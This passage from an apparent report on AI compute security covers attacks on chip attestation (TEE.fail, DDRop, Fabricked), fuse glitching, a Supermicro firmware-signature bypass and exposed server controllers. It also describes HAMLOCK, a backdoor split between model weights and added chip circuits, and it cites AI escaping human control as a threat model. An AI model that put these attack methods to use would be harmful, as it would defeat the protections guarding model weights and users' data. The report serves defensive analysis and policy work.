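MacDonald and colleagues don't give the share of findings in unchangeable parts, but these counts put it between 8% and 22%. The lower figure counts only the five findings in circuitry, and the upper one assumes that all nine findings for the companion controller were in boot ROM. But the 64 findings probably include repeats, because 37 of them come from nine scans of the same firmware and the researchers did not remove duplicates between scans. They scanned each of the other parts once, and in those the share is between 19% and 52%. This share depends heavily on which code they chose to scan, so it is a poor guide to roots of trust in general.

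A confirmed finding may not be a usable attack, because the researchers counted missing countermeasures as real flaws even when an attacker would need another capability to exploit them, such as a way to glitch the chip. Caliptra's reviewers disagreed about such cases. More than one reviewer labelled 56 of the findings from Mjolnir and the simpler tools it was tested against, and they agreed 51% of the time, no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself. The researchers went back to the code to settle 26 disputes and counted 20 as real flaws. Mjolnir's best result on the runtime firmware was 24 real flaws in 24 findings, including six that the researchers settled this way.

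The tests also ran on simulated hardware, not finished chips. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details until the projects have fixes, so outsiders can't tell whether the OpenTitan chips already in Chromebooks have the five circuit flaws.

Mjolnir also misses many flaws. In another experiment, the researchers scanned a March 2026 release of Caliptra's firmware with 34 flaws that its developers fixed later. The descriptions of eight name the boot ROM, so a maker that had already put that ROM into silicon couldn't apply those fixes. Mjolnir found ten of the 34 with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. One of the 34 could let an attacker bypass secure boot by exploiting the time between checking firmware and using it, much like the flaw from 2023. With Flash, Mjolnir found this flaw but then wrongly dismissed it.

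A scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware cost about $8 to $180, depending on the model. At that price, a maker can scan every proposed change, as already happens in three repositories. But an attacker can afford it too, and can keep scanning a published ROM with better models for as long as the chips remain in use. Publishing a design therefore makes it more important to search it thoroughly for flaws before manufacture.

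### A mining card and its fuses

A flaw in how a chip protects its fuses can be serious, because fuses hold key fingerprints, debug locks and minimum versions. In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate reported such a flaw in NVIDIA's GA100, the chip used in the A100 accelerator. She worked on the CMP 170HX, a 2021 mining card that has the same chip with much of its memory and computing power switched off. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, she used voltage faults to write fuses that NVIDIA had meant to lock, and raised the card's memory from 8 to 80 gigabytes.

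Kate needed physical access to the card and had to alter its electronics. Each card took between one and 48 hours, and the changes were permanent. She reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board she used, which suggests that such attacks now take less specialist skill.

She blames the design of the fuses. Since nobody can restore a blown fuse, blowing more of them should only restrict a chip further, but on the GA100 it can remove restrictions. NVIDIA has not commented publicly, and it can do little about cards it has already sold.

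Her work does not show that anyone can break attestation on later GPUs. The GA100 is older than Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation with confidential computing, and she left even some ordinary A100 functions untested. The H100's attestation key depends partly on measurements of security fuses, so a similar flaw in the H100 would be worrying, but her experiments give no evidence of one.

### TEE.fail and the keys behind attestation

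*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that extracted attestation keys from fully patched Intel servers. An attacker needs administrator control of the server and physical access to its memory modules to insert an interposer, a small circuit board for observing traffic between the processor and memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The TEE.fail team built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment, and say a hobbyist could do the same.

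The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which leaks enough information to recover a key. On Intel machines, the team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign TDX quotes. They could then sign quotes containing any measurements on an unprotected computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

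The team used a relay attack to pass NVIDIA's check without stealing a key from a GPU. They presented genuine evidence from a GPU in another computer while running a language model interface and a programming tool with no protection. Tying the GPU's evidence to the virtual machine's quote doesn't stop this attack if the attacker can forge the quote.

The chip makers did not offer a repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors among the platforms involved and maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change its memory encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigations, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

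If Intel knew that a processor's key had been stolen, it could revoke that processor's certificate. But forged quotes look genuine, so Intel might never find out about the theft, and the attacker could use the same equipment to steal another processor's key.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from September, made the physical part easier. The attacker makes one brief visit to install a board whose parts cost $159, and does the rest in software. The board drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. The memory encryption can't detect this because it doesn't check whether the data is current.

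De Meulemeester and colleagues could read a victim's memory on Intel TDX. They could also give their own virtual machine the measurement of an approved one, and the processor then issued a valid attestation report for it. TDX's stronger memory-integrity setting would protect the victim but would not prevent the forged measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, and that both companies again consider the attack outside their threat models.

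Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a software-only attack in which a malicious host exploits how AMD's processors route memory traffic during start-up. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* introduced another attack on the same routing. Both let the host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD can't dismiss these as physical attacks, because they come from the host, which SEV-SNP is designed to keep out. A firmware update can presumably correct the routing, but the second attack suggests that fixing one flaw may leave others.

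### A backdoor that no measurement covers

Firmware measurements cover code and settings, so they can match the expected values even on a chip with a malicious circuit. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida showed how an attacker could exploit this gap with HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between a model and the chip that runs it. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a chosen pattern, such as a small coloured square, appears in an image. One tiny circuit in the chip detects those values, and another pushes the model towards the attacker's answer.

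The simplest version of the attack made every model tested, across four datasets, misclassify every image with the pattern. Without the malicious chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of those images, so two programs designed to find tampered models found nothing. The circuits added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, which would be hard to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation when comparing a clean chip with an altered one.

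Attestation would not reveal circuits that a factory had added to a chip. The firmware would be genuine and its hashes would match. The chip could also have a valid certificate, because the maker may not know about the added circuits when it issues one.

A hash of the model might still expose the attack. In the scenarios the researchers describe, the manufacturer changes the weights after the owner hands over the model, so the file would no longer match the owner's original. However, a malicious chip might report a false hash. Reloading the original weights would probably disable this particular backdoor, but it would leave the circuits in place.

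HAMLOCK is less of a threat to an AI server than to a device that arrives with its model installed. A server's owner loads their own weights onto a general-purpose GPU, so an attacker would have to tamper with both the GPU and the model. The published experiments cover only image classifiers, but Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the method to extend to language models, and his team is working on this. He recommends defending against the attack by inspecting finished silicon for added circuits and monitoring how the model behaves in use.

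### AMD's shield for the back of a chip

One answer to physical attacks is to build sensors into the chip's package. AMD has announced three tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which are reprogrammable processors for uses such as defence systems and data-centre networking. A second piece of silicon covers the back of the main one, where an attacker could otherwise watch transistors or inject faults with a laser. This shield detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes it. The devices have an additional detector for voltage glitches.

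AMD says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the protection covers only specified physical attacks. TechRadar points out that AMD's product page does not publicly link to the documents that define those attacks. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so nobody outside AMD can test the shield before then.

A shield like this would probably not have stopped TEE.fail or DDRop, because both attack the connection between the processor and memory, which lies outside the processor's package. The announcement doesn't change what AMD promises for its server processors.

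### Physical attacks when the operator is the suspect

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes trusted execution environments as separating three roles: who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. The dispute over physical attacks arises because whoever runs the chip also has physical access to it.

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case, because they published the limits of their threat models and expect the data centre to provide physical security. Stronger encryption can also restrict how much memory is protected. Intel's older design for personal computers did not have the weakness that TEE.fail exploits, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, much less than a large model's data needs. Intel switched to the weaker method to support up to a terabyte.

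De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They point out that a rogue technician, a government with legal powers or someone who intercepts a shipment could get the brief access that DDRop needs.

AMD's record suggests that its threat model doesn't fully determine which faults it fixes. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declines to mitigate an attack that needs access to the motherboard, because it is out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and is out of scope, but AMD released new firmware for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. The obvious difference is that firmware could help in the second case, so "out of scope" may sometimes mean that a company can't repair the fault in chips it has already sold.

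Whether the exclusion matters depends on which part of the operator a customer distrusts. A hospital that rents GPUs from a large cloud company is probably most worried about remote intruders and administrators who never enter the server hall. They would need an accomplice inside to use an interposer, and the cloud company would lose a lot of business if anyone caught it planting one, so confidential computing is still worth having for this hospital.

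It is a poor fit for networks that anyone can join by presenting a valid quote, because an unknown operator can tamper with a server at home. Chuang and colleagues report that several such networks are starting to verify that machines are in a secure data centre, or to accept only particular processors in known locations. These checks make physical access much harder to get, though they don't repair the chips.

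Model providers are in a worse position when they send encrypted weights to a customer's building, because the customer controls the server and can spend months with it. If the customer forged a quote with a stolen Intel key and used genuine evidence from a GPU elsewhere, the key broker could release the model's key to ordinary software. The lease code would then never run. A location check would pass, because the server would be where the provider expected it. A list of approved processors would not help much either, since the customer would have physical access to the approved ones.

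A provider that trusts the customer company but not all of its employees can use locked cages, tamper-evident seals and inspections. If the provider suspects the company itself, those measures are much weaker, and it would do better to keep its most valuable weights in a building it controls.

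## Disabling chips remotely, and who may do so

A model provider that distrusts a customer can keep its weights on its own premises, but a chip maker cannot hold back chips it has already sold, and neither can a government that allowed their export. Some researchers and legislators therefore want a way to control chips after they leave the country. Their proposals range from checking a chip's location to disabling it, though people often treat these as the same thing in public debate.

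### Four ways to withdraw a chip

| Act | What the chip can still do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from an approved list | Run anything, for anyone who doesn't check the list | Today's attestation |
| Refuse it keys | Run anything except the models those keys encrypt | Today's attestation and a key broker |
| Let its usage licence expire | Nothing, or only small jobs, until someone renews the licence | New firmware and a protected counter or clock |
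| Make it stop working | Nothing | New firmware that obeys a stop command, or added circuits that destroy part of the chip |

Approved lists and keys restrict only people who need someone else's approval or model. A company training its own model on its own data with a thousand smuggled GPUs needs neither. Licences and stop commands act on the chip itself, so they could stop that company too.

If no message arrives, a chip that waits for a stop command keeps running, while a chip with a licence eventually stops.

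In principle, an update could add either to many existing GPUs, because firmware already controls whether a GPU accepts work. But the owner has to install the update, and one who expects it to cause trouble will keep the old firmware. The maker would do better to build the check in before sale and set the minimum firmware version so that no earlier release will run.

### A 90-day licence, step by step

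Suppose an issuer, which could be the chip maker or a government office, licenses GPUs for 90 days of operation at a time. One workable design would go like this:

1. In the factory, the maker certifies the chip's identity key and stores a hash of the issuer's public key in fuses.
2. To request a licence, the chip generates a nonce and signs it together with its firmware version.
3. The issuer checks the signature and certificate, and decides whether this chip should have a licence. If so, it signs a permission that contains the chip's identity, the nonce and an allowance of 2,160 hours.
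4. The chip verifies the permission, sets a protected counter to zero and starts accepting work.
5. The counter rises by one for each hour of operation.
6. At 1,440 hours, or day 60, the chip requests a new licence.
7. If the counter reaches 2,160 before a new licence arrives, the firmware refuses further work.

At every start, the firmware checks four conditions:

issuer's signature is valid

identity in licence = chip's identity

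nonce in licence = nonce the chip last accepted

hours used < hours allowed

The identity check and the nonce prevent the owner from using one licence on multiple chips or reusing it after it expires, respectively. The chip doesn't need an internet connection. The owner's staff can carry the request and the reply on a memory stick, since they cannot forge either.

The counter is harder to build. Counting each hour with a fuse would use up 8,760 fuses a year, so the chip needs a replay-resistant rewritable counter, like those that can hold a minimum firmware version. Counting only hours of operation also lets a smuggler store a chip for a year without using any of its licence. A battery-powered clock would keep running in storage, but the chip would have to treat a flat battery as an expired licence, even if the owner was honest.

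As with a key lease, how soon a chip can be disabled depends on the renewal schedule. If the issuer decides to stop renewing an owner's licence, the chip stops after another 30 to 90 days of operation. If the issuer's service breaks down, every chip has at least 30 days left. Anyone who can rewrite fuses, as Kate did on her mining card, might be able to replace the issuer's key and sign their own licences.

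### FlexHEG: a second processor that enforces rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to put each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with an additional "guarantee processor". All data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also observe some of the chip's internal state, encrypt outgoing data and sign statements about it.

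The simplest configuration only verifies claims. A thousand devices could combine their signed records to show that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. In a stricter configuration, the guarantee processor would also enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence only for computations above a certain size.

The rules would arrive as signed firmware. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner or a group of states could sign it. To keep every device current, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed an update at a set interval, such as every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by not signing one, much as with an expiring licence.

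If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing claims. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this system apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on both security and the complexity of the rules. They list the research that should come first:

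- an open design for the guarantee processor, perhaps based on OpenTitan or Caliptra
- protocols that use today's attestation to prove claims about training, starting with the amount of computation
- seals and cameras that reveal tampering with chips already in use
- a study of whether processors already inside accelerators could do the job after a firmware update
- a reliable way to log what an accelerator does
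- algorithms that let a device decide locally whether its use complies with the rules

Putting the memory inside the enclosure would block the attack route that TEE.fail and DDRop used, as long as the enclosure is not breached. The compliance algorithms may be harder to design, because some rules depend on facts outside the chip. For example, a device that searches software for vulnerabilities has no way to detect whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

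### The case for disabling, premise by premise

The argument for remote disabling needs all of these claims to be true:

1. Some uses of large numbers of AI chips could do very serious harm.
2. Those uses require advanced chips that few companies can make.
3. The threat of punishment will not deter everyone.
4. Some chips will end up where inspectors and courts cannot reach them.
5. A mechanism in the chip would prevent more harm than its failures and misuse would cause.

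Petrie and colleagues support the first claim with examples they call speculative to varying degrees, such as terrorists getting help with biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. The second claim holds for the largest training runs but not for everything dangerous, and they accept that determined groups will always find some chips outside the system. On the third claim, they argue that terrorists may not care about punishment and that powerful states can resist it.

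The fourth claim has the best evidence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in the article, says smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on, sometimes 10,000 at a time. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

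However, smuggled chips are the least likely to receive a stop command, because their new owner can keep them off the internet. Smuggling is therefore a reason to use licences that expire by themselves rather than a kill switch that must receive a message.

### NVIDIA's objections, and how far they reach

Most of the dispute concerns the fifth claim. After a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in an August 2025 blog post (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

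NVIDIA calls a built-in disabling control a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compares such a control to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in that system, and NVIDIA argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The company does not object to optional software that the user controls, such as the remote wipe on a phone.

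The security objection is strong against stop commands. If 100,000 GPUs obey any stop command signed with a certain key, a thief who copies the key could stop all the connected ones within minutes, and permanently if the command blows fuses. An expiring licence is safer in this respect, because someone who stole the licence key could keep banned chips running but could not cancel the permissions that other chips already hold. To stop those chips, an attacker would have to prevent the issuer from signing for at least a month.

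A stolen firmware key would be worse than a stolen licence key, since malicious firmware could do almost anything to a chip, including disabling it. That risk exists whether or not the maker adds a kill switch. But a rule requiring owners to install updates every three months would increase it, because cautious owners could no longer wait to see what an update did to other people's machines.

Petrie and colleagues' proposal, published before NVIDIA's post, addresses some of these objections. A FlexHEG would have a public design that anyone could audit, unlike a secret backdoor. A public design doesn't settle NVIDIA's point about consent, because an owner can know about a licence and still be unable to refuse it. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse. To reduce it, they suggest requiring several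 major states to approve every rule, or having the devices only verify claims and not enforce anything.

An open design also doesn't protect a vendor from its own government. The US order on Fable 5 took effect at once, and Anthropic cut off every user within hours. A government could similarly order a licence issuer to refuse renewals to an allied country during a trade dispute. Under the 90-day scheme, chips in that country's hospitals and companies would keep working for one to three months, giving their owners that long to negotiate or find other chips.

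NVIDIA warns that kill switches would damage trust in American technology, but it is hard to predict how many foreign buyers would leave. China is suspicious of NVIDIA, but US export controls also reduce sales there, so lost sales in China are not a reliable measure of what a kill switch would cost. Buyers elsewhere would need a comparable chip from another supplier before they could switch, and they may find one more easily in a few years than they can now.

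Better verification could also increase exports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States bans sales of high-end chips to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If the government could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might replace some bans with narrower rules and let American companies sell more.

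Licences cannot control chips that lack the mechanism. Owners will keep chips sold before it was introduced, and Petrie and colleagues expect some groups to stockpile them. A state with its own chip factories could also leave an agreement by making chips without guarantee processors. But older chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year, so a mechanism introduced now would matter more later.

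### The Chip Security Act

The main U.S. bill on this subject is the Chip Security Act, and its requirements have changed since its introduction. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025. Its counterpart, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that covered products "be outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification".

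The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. It gives the Secretary a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of user. Existing security practices can count as chip security mechanisms, and the Secretary can waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

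Asianet Newsable, relying on a press release from the House's select committee on China, reports that the bill requires location verification. Both accounts could be fair if companies may choose among several methods. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that revised wording was also circulating. By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the Act in the final defence package. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) describes a requirement that exported AI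 chips have either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion.

Congress had not yet passed the package or published its final text. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Eastland describes no requirement to disable chips.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

A location check estimates where a chip is, and someone then has to decide what to do with the result. One common method measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its identity key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply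 from a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy or the owner may have added a delay. The owner can't pass the check by relaying the challenge to a chip in another country, because the relay takes time. Someone with a stolen identity key could defeat the check by using a cheap computer near the landmark to sign the replies. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the research centre CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two buildings in the same city.

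An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The company said it aimed to help fight "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

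TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program on each server that reads data about the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, it also uses attestation. The program has read-only access, so it cannot disable the GPUs, and an owner who controls the server can presumably remove it. NVIDIA's 2025 post defended monitoring software that customers use knowingly and with consent. These customers will know about the software, but they must now consent to it as a condition of doing business.

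NVIDIA also plans physical inspections and says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Voltgrid News reports that the company gave no start date.

A location check can be used to disable a chip if the chip's operation depends on the result. A licence issuer could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that failed the check, or a FlexHEG could stop working when it was too far from an approved landmark. A buyer who accepts location checks should therefore ask whether a later firmware update could add such a rule, and who would sign that update.

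### Sharing the power to sign

Deciding who may disable chips would be harder under an agreement between rival states. Baker and colleagues treat security features built into AI chips as one of six largely independent ways to verify such an agreement. They think these features could give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but warn of severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers.

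The chip's designer is an especially powerful supplier because it can sign firmware. Inspectors could approve one version, and the next day the designer could sign another that reported only half of the computation used in training. Secure boot would accept it. Attestation might reveal that the firmware had changed, but the designer also issues the certificates that attestation relies on. A rival state would have good reason to demand that the chips accept only firmware that both sides had signed. If a chip's permanent code recognises only the designer's key, no update can add this requirement. Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need replacing.

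Caliptra already requires two signatures on its own firmware, the vendor's and the owner's. An international scheme could have more signers and require only some of them to agree. Suppose five states each hold a key, and they take one hour, four hours, one day, three days and 14 days to review a request:

| Signatures needed | Time to approve | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block approval |
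|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 hour | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 day | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 14 days | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures protects owners if the signatures authorise a stop command. If all five states have to sign, any one of them can prevent a shutdown. Requiring all five to sign licence renewals has the opposite effect, because any one state could stop every chip by refusing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions. For an expiring licence, that means several parties must also agree before a renewal can be blocked. A three-of-five rule does this fairly well, since it takes three states to renew a licence and three to block it.

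Shared signing also slows security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, waiting 14 days for the last signature could do more damage than the designer would have done by signing alone. The states could let the designer sign ordinary fixes alone and reserve joint signatures for changes to the rules, but only if the designer's code cannot alter the part that enforces them. A separate guarantee processor would help prevent that, though fixes to that processor would still need joint approval. In emergencies, two states could sign a temporary release that expires after 14 days unless a third approves it.

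How quickly a stop command must take effect depends on what the chips are doing. A one-day delay hardly matters for a three-month training run, but it makes the command useless against a cyberattack that is over in an hour.

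## What deployed servers and current standards show

Proposals to license or stop chips remotely assume that firmware rejects unsigned code and that somebody acts when a check fails. Evidence from deployed servers gives reason to doubt both, although most of it concerns management controllers in general, not AI servers.

### Controllers on the internet and inside companies

Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, surveyed BMCs and similar devices in two separate groups. The first was on the public internet. He ran 79 searches on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, which returned 170,869 addresses, and 126,151 of them answered his probes. The second was an anonymised sample of devices on the internal networks of customers of runZero, the security company he co-founded.

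Many BMCs accept commands through a protocol called the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). In the first internet scan, 40,634 devices answered IPMI requests. A later count found 50,945. It was probably higher because it included direct IPMI probes of the whole IPv4 address range, which Kerner describes in Network World.

| Measure | Public internet | Customers' internal networks |
|---|---|---|
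| Devices found | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Give out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Need no credential, using flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Need no credential, including the new flaws | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

Decoys are part of the reason internal networks look worse than the public internet. Moore classified 27,796 of the devices in the first internet scan as honeypots, which imitate vulnerable machines to attract attackers. He didn't test them for flaws but left them in the total. Removing about that many devices from the total raises the public share in the last row from 22.9% to roughly 29%, the same as inside companies. The difference in password hashes remains large, at about 24% on the public internet and 47% inside companies.

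The machines did not change between the last two rows. The increase shows what an attacker could do after learning of the new flaws. Its size is uncertain because Moore's DEF CON version of *Lights Out*, which also counts default and weak passwords, gives a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. The current share is fairly similar in the two talks, but the increase on the internet is between about 2.6-fold and 11.6-fold.

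Neither group is a sample of AI servers. Moore sorted devices by type and maker, not by the work their servers do. Kerner reports that some of the affected devices carry a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password, so the groups include some AI-capable machines, but their share is unknown. Customers of a company that finds unmanaged devices may also differ from other companies, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

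The number of exposed controllers seems to have fallen since 2013, although Kerner writes that exposure has got worse. Moore cites a 2013 census that found 100,000 controllers on the internet, about twice as many as answered IPMI in 2026.

### What the 123 findings are

Moore reports 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. He rates 23 critical or high and 100 medium or lower, and an attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of them. The high shares in the table come from a few flaws in widely used software. He and his colleagues drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Outsiders can't reproduce much of the work yet because runZero is withholding technical details until the vendors have had time to respond.

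One of the flaws is in OpenBMC, open-source firmware used by Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField and several large cloud companies. According to Kerner, an attacker who requests an invalid privilege level during login can make the controller check the password against a default key in OpenBMC's code. Anyone can read that key, so the attacker can log in as any user.

The password hashes in the table come from a much older fault, which the researcher Dan Farmer published in 2013. When a client gives a user name, the BMC replies with a code before the client has proved anything:

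code = HMAC(password, session numbers || random values || device ID || role || user name)

HMAC is a common kind of message authentication code. An attacker knows every input to the code except the password, and can try passwords on another computer until one produces the same code. The BMC records no failed logins, so it can't lock the account. The IPMI standard requires the BMC to send this code, so an owner can remove the fault only by turning IPMI off.

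Many HPE controllers ship with an eight-digit password. One GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. Moore recovered the factory passwords of 694 HPE controllers in service at 84 organisations. Of these, 269 were running the last firmware HPE issued for their generation, so someone had presumably kept them up to date without changing the password.

An intruder with administrator access to a BMC can restart the server and boot it from a disk image of their choice. Reaching the memory of a running server is harder. Moore found that HPE's iLO 4 controller can read and write host memory through one of its drivers, but that the server's input-output memory management unit can block such access from common ASPEED controller chips. Eclypsium's attack on a model's answers required similar protections to be off.

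### How Supermicro controllers accepted altered firmware

A BMC should at least refuse altered firmware from an intruder who has logged in. Binarly, a company that sells firmware analysis tools, tested this on Supermicro boards. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how these BMCs check an update:

1. The BMC reads Supermicro's public key from its current firmware.
2. It reads a table in the new image that lists which regions the signature covers.
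3. It hashes those regions together and checks the signature against the result.

The second step is weak because the attacker supplies the table. An attacker can move the original code to an empty part of the image, put altered code in its place, and edit the table to point to the original. The BMC then hashes the original code, accepts the signature, and installs the altered code along with the original.

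NVIDIA's security researchers found the first version of this flaw. Supermicro fixed it in January 2025, and Binarly got past two successive fixes. The history on one board, the X12STW-F, went like this:

| Fix | What the BMC now required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, January 2025 | Listed regions at approved addresses | Binarly put its own table ahead of the genuine one |
| Second, 2025 | The table at a fixed address, inside a listed region | Binarly listed a region one byte long at that address |
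| Third, January 2026 | The whole table in the signed data, and the other regions at approved addresses | Binarly found no way past it |

Supermicro advertised another board, the X13SEM-F, as having a hardware root of trust for its BMC. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Binarly's altered operating-system kernel ran whether or not this feature was on. The board checked only the bootloader at start-up, so nothing checked the kernel after the flawed update had installed it.

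Ivanov confirms that the January 2026 fixes work, but lists remaining weaknesses. Supermicro kept the same signing key, so its signatures on flawed versions are still valid. The BMC rejects those versions only because they store regions at addresses it no longer allows. This blocks rollback for now, but if a later release used the same layout as the January version, the address check would not prevent rollback from that release to the January version, whereas a stored minimum version could. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks also run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control might bypass them.

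Supermicro lists more than 100 affected board models and says it knows of no malicious use. Some boards need an intermediate firmware version before they can take the fix, which makes it easier for an operator to leave a few machines unpatched. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* notes that an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing the image. On some boards, login flaws like those Moore found could provide that access.

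### Whether reinstalling the server removes an implant

Eclypsium's Cloudborne research showed that malicious code in a BMC survives reinstalling the server's operating system. Replacing the server's disk doesn't remove it either, because the code is in the BMC's own flash memory.

Updating the BMC's firmware may also fail, since the compromised firmware handles the update and reports the result. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE controllers in 2021. It falsely reported that it had installed upgrades and stayed in place. A technician can avoid this problem by writing clean firmware to the flash chip with an external programmer, or by replacing the board.

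Moore also found a way for an attacker to persist without changing the firmware. One vendor's BMCs let an administrator restore settings from an unsigned archive, and an attacker can use the archive to add a file that the BMC runs at every start. A reset doesn't remove the file, and a measurement that covered only the firmware would not detect it.

Binarly warns that such implants could let attackers reach other tenants' data and models in AI data centres. The company gives no example of this happening to an AI server, but the Cloudborne research makes it plausible.

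### What the SL5 draft asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements far above anything in these surveys. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. They thank security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing, but this doesn't mean that either company endorses the text. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and will probably change.

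"SL5" means Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. It should plausibly withstand an operation by about 1,000 experts, working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. This first draft covers only what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Several requirements concern accelerators that have direct access to the most sensitive models:

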